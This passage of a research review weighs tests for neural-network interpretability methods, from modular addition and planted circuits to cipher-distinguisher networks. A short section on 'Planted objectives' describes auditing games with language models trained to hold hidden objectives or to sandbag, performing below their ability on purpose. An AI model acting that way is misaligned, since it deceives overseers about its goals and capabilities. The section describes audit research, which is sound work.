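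Other researchers begin with a candidate algorithm and look for the units that carry out its steps. Even XOR has many candidate algorithms, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Researchers test a match with a form of activation patching, in which they give the matched units the activity they have on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

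Larger networks had even more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

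An explanation of a network that computes XOR has to match its output on only four possible inputs. Gohr's network gives a graded score to any of 2⁶⁴ inputs, which should rule out many more candidate explanations. But the work on Speck also produced two procedures, averaging over round keys and summing over differences, that compute the same sum in a different order. A network's scores alone could not show which procedure it resembled. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

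### The dispute over modular addition

Modular addition is the best-known test task in interpretability research. It is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The cipher Speck uses the same operation, but the networks in modular addition studies receive each number as a single symbol instead of a row of bits.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and described the whole algorithm. The network places the numbers on a circle and uses trigonometric identities to add their angles. The researchers supported this account by examining the weights and removing selected frequencies from the network's activity.

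*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the idea to other operations, such as combining permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers trained permutation networks under identical conditions and found that they worked differently.

Even for addition, the circle left room for more than one algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention, which gives every input the same weight. They concluded that the first adds angles, which they called the Clock algorithm, and that the second takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which they called the Pizza algorithm. The two algorithms give a possible answer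 c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, or a multiple of it. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. If two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, and the sum can't be recovered from it. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. To compensate, the network uses several circles with the numbers in different orders. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

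The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula might have accepted it.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) have since disputed the conclusion about the other network in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the models that Zhong and colleagues had published, along with hundreds of their own, looking at groups of neurons with the same frequency just after the attention layer. The activity there should form a circle if a network adds angles and a filled disc if it takes midpoints. They found the disc in both kinds of network, and concluded that both use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise in practice, though they could still measure small differences between the two kinds.

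McCracken and colleagues had already argued that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together identify the correct one.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons' separate signals combine into an answer. In their two-layer networks, each neuron responds to a single frequency and its signal is often misleading by itself, but the errors cancel across many neurons, much as in a majority vote.

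Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, each with a known answer, yet researchers have spent more than three years revising their account of how networks compute it. Complete knowledge of a cipher network's data may likewise not be enough to determine how the network works.

### Transformers with planted circuits

Researchers can avoid this kind of dispute by building the mechanism into the network themselves, for example with the compiler Tracr. But most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, and each feature is stored separately, so the network does not look like a trained one. *Tracr* also states that compiling a full language model this way will probably never be possible.

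The transformers in *InterpBench* are more realistic because their weights come from ordinary training with one added requirement. The training procedure repeatedly replaces part of the network's activity with activity from another input. The output must then change exactly as it would in the original program if that part belongs to the planned circuit, and stay the same if it doesn't. The collection contains 86 such transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one based on a circuit previously described in the language model GPT-2.

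On planted circuits, where the correct answer is known, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing. ACDC finds circuits by testing a network's connections and removing those that have little effect, while subnetwork probing learns which parts of a network to keep. The result settled a comparison that earlier studies had left open, because they could not show that ACDC was better.

The extra training used to plant the circuits also made the models' gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, unusually small. This may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on ordinary networks. When the researchers set units outside the circuit to zero, the output sometimes changed, so the planted circuits may not be the complete mechanism, although setting units to zero is an unreliable test. The models are also tiny and perform only one task each.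 The researchers did not use them to test sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Researchers still use planted programs in 2026. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They made 100 transformers for each program and used them to test a method that tells whether two networks share an algorithm without describing the algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to the counting programs.

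In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small trained transformers, the reverse of what Tracr does. They often found a simple program when the transformer could also handle inputs longer than those in its training data.

### A benchmark with one answer key

Language models are much larger, and nobody planted their mechanisms. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

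For these models, the benchmark measures how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model with a planted circuit for the Mary-and-John task, to check whether a method finds the right connections. They report the probability that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81, while a random ranking scored 0.44.

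The two kinds of score can rank the same method very differently. Edge activation patching replaces the signal on each connection in turn and measures the effect exactly. On GPT-2, it found circuits that matched the model's behaviour better than any other method's, but on the planted circuit it scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking. Without the planted circuit, the GPT-2 result would have looked like a clear success. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

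The benchmark's arithmetic task involves carries, as the Speck explanations do. Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that a language model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 to the tens. To test this, they replaced the activity thought to represent the carry with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should then answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama's best layer, this worked 65% of the time with a method trained to find the carry, 58% with selected neurons and 55% with features from a sparse autoencoder. Nobody knows how much of the shortfall is due to the methods and how much is due to Llama adding in some other way.

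*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and several matched or beat earlier methods on the language models. The published results include no scores on the planted circuit. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition.

### Predicting pseudo-random numbers

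Networks that predict pseudo-random number generators are closer to the cipher networks. A generator is a short program whose output looks random, and researchers can produce as much of it as they like. One common type, the linear congruential generator, repeats a single formula:

next state = (a · state + c) mod m

*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers can learn to continue such sequences even when the values of a and c are new to them. The networks learned to factorise m and to represent numbers digit by digit. This makes sense when m is a power of two, because the lowest bit of the state repeats every two steps, the next bit every four, and so on.

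*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) then studied permuted congruential generators, which hide this pattern by shifting, XORing and rotating the bits before outputting some of them. One transformer was given 8-bit outputs from a generator with a 16-bit state. After 128 outputs, it predicted the next ones with nearly perfect accuracy. In general, the number of outputs needed was about half the square root of the modulus m.

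That is far more than the minimum. The starting state and the two constants contain about 45 unknown bits, and each output reveals up to 8, so six outputs might be enough for someone with unlimited computing power. Like Gohr's network, this one achieves less than the data allow.

Tao and Barkeshli also found a clear structure inside the network, which groups the generator's 256 possible outputs by how many 0s they contain and how those 0s form runs, treating each byte as a ring. The bytes 00010111 and 00101110, for example, both contain a run of three 0s and a run of one, and each is a rotation of the other. This makes sense because the generator's last step is a rotation by a varying amount, which changes neither property. But the grouping describes only how the network represents its input, and Tao and Barkeshli leave a full account of the mechanism to future work.

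### Planted objectives

In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a hidden objective, and auditors who don't know the objective try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced these audits for hidden objectives in 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covers models that deliberately perform below their ability.

These games are the most realistic test of the group, because they use language models and auditors try to answer a question that safety researchers have about real systems. But the people who trained the model can describe the objective without knowing which weights produce it, and the training may also have taught the model something they didn't intend. Auditors can sometimes find the objective by questioning the model, so their success isn't necessarily evidence that a method for examining its internal activity works.

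### Where the cipher networks fit

The tests differ in which parts of the answer researchers have:

| Test | Source of the data | Best possible result | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | exact rule | 100% | learned, still under dispute |
| Tracr | exact program | 100% | written into the weights |
| *InterpBench* | exact program | 100% | trained in, checked by intervention |
| Language models in MIB | templates and exam questions | 100% | hypotheses only |
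| Pseudo-random generators | exact program | nearly 100% after enough outputs | learned, partly described |
| Planted objectives | chosen training data | no single measure | objective known, weights unexplained |
| Speck and Simon | exact program | calculated, often far below 100% | learned, unknown |

The cipher networks are unusual because the best possible accuracy is limited and known, exactly or approximately. At seven rounds of Speck, nobody can do much better than 62%, so researchers can measure how much of the available information a network uses and how much of that an explanation accounts for. In a language model, they usually can't tell whether an error comes from missing information or poor use of it.

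The mechanism inside a cipher network is no more certain than the mechanism inside a network trained on modular addition. The best hand-built distinguishers for Speck are evidence about what information a network uses, but they do not establish what its weights compute. If an interpretability method returned a different computation from the one in these distinguishers, the method might be wrong, or the network might have achieved similar scores in a different way.

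### Has anyone used them as a test?

No published work appears to have proposed neural distinguishers as a test for interpretability methods, or to have applied sparse autoencoders or automated circuit discovery to one. Cryptographers and interpretability researchers mostly publish in different places, so an attempt may have gone unnoticed.

In the closest work, which concerns power measurements, Karayalçin and colleagues looked for features first and then determined how they affect the output, as is usual in mechanistic interpretability. They could compare what they found with the recorded shares. Tao and Barkeshli call their generators a "controlled benchmark" for what transformers can learn, not for methods of explaining them.

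Cryptographers did most of the work on distinguishers to learn about ciphers, so they could stop once they had found a better distinguisher or proved a rule. A test of interpretability methods would have to start from those results, give several methods the same trained network, and compare their claims with what cryptographers know.

### The case for the test

A test based on cipher networks would be a useful addition to planted circuits, mainly for checking claims about what information a network uses, partly because the answers are hard to guess. People usually have an idea of how a model might add two numbers or complete a sentence about Mary and John, and can read that idea into its activity. Few people would guess that a Speck network is sensitive to the last two bits of a number hidden in the XOR of two ciphertext halves.

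The answer has been public since 2023, so people or AI systems testing a method may already know it. But a tester could change the rotation amounts in Speck or choose another input difference, which would change the bits that matter. The tester could then work out the new answer from the same theory. The calculations would also take much less computing time with a smaller block.

Researchers can adjust the difficulty by changing the number of rounds, since the short rules for Speck explain less of a network's advantage as the number increases. The seven-round SKINNY network, with its eight equations, would be an easier case. A series of such tasks would show where a method begins to fail, which is harder to learn from unrelated language tasks.

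Scoring can also be unusually exact. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of the second input largely defines the task in an intervention experiment. This choice is partly a matter of judgement when the inputs are sentences, but a researcher who applies a blinding value to a cipher knows precisely which relations survive. If there are few enough input bits, the researcher can check every case. Zhang and colleagues did this for SKINNY, although they note that it would be infeasible for their original network.

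Ciphers can also show when a method finds something that isn't there. The theory for Simon, for example, rules out certain explanations in advance, so a method that gives one of them is wrong. *InterpBench* allows a similar check on parts of a network outside the planted circuit, but in most language models nobody knows what a correct explanation should leave out.

### The case against

Not knowing the network's mechanism is a serious limitation, because much interpretability research aims to find it. A method could correctly identify the bits that matter in a Speck network but describe the computation wrongly, and comparing the network with the known optimum would not reveal the mistake. Planted circuits are better for testing such descriptions, despite their side effects.

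A correct answer would also not prove that the method had found it in the network. Bao and colleagues relied partly on an analysis of the cipher, and the SKINNY rule could be recovered with linear algebra, without any network. A fair test would therefore have to compare each method's results with what someone can find out without looking inside the network.

The data are also unlike language. Each input is 64 bits that look random, and the useful information lies mostly in XORs, which is probably why LIME failed on the Speck network. That weakness would matter much less in a task where single words have strong effects.

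Sparse autoencoders may face a similar problem. They work best if each feature is inactive most of the time, as a feature for a rare topic would be, but the XOR of two random bits has a 50% chance of being 1. A sparse autoencoder could do badly on a distinguisher and still be useful on a language model. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on small, simple models won't give faithful results on large ones. That argument is weaker for ciphers, because the small task may be difficult in a way that the large one is not.

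Gohr's network is also small and convolutional. Llama-3.1-8B has about 80,000 times as many parameters, and many circuit-finding methods work with the attention heads of transformers, which Gohr's network lacks. Researchers could reduce these differences by training transformers on cipher data. Tao and Barkeshli's largest transformer had 52 million parameters and learned from generators whose output looks almost as hard to learn from.

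Later work on modular addition suggests that size and architecture are not the only obstacles to transfer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports that this mechanism consists of 28 neurons in a single layer. Nobody could have predicted this from the small networks alone, which might instead suggest that a language model counts months on a circle of twelve and weekdays on a circle of seven.
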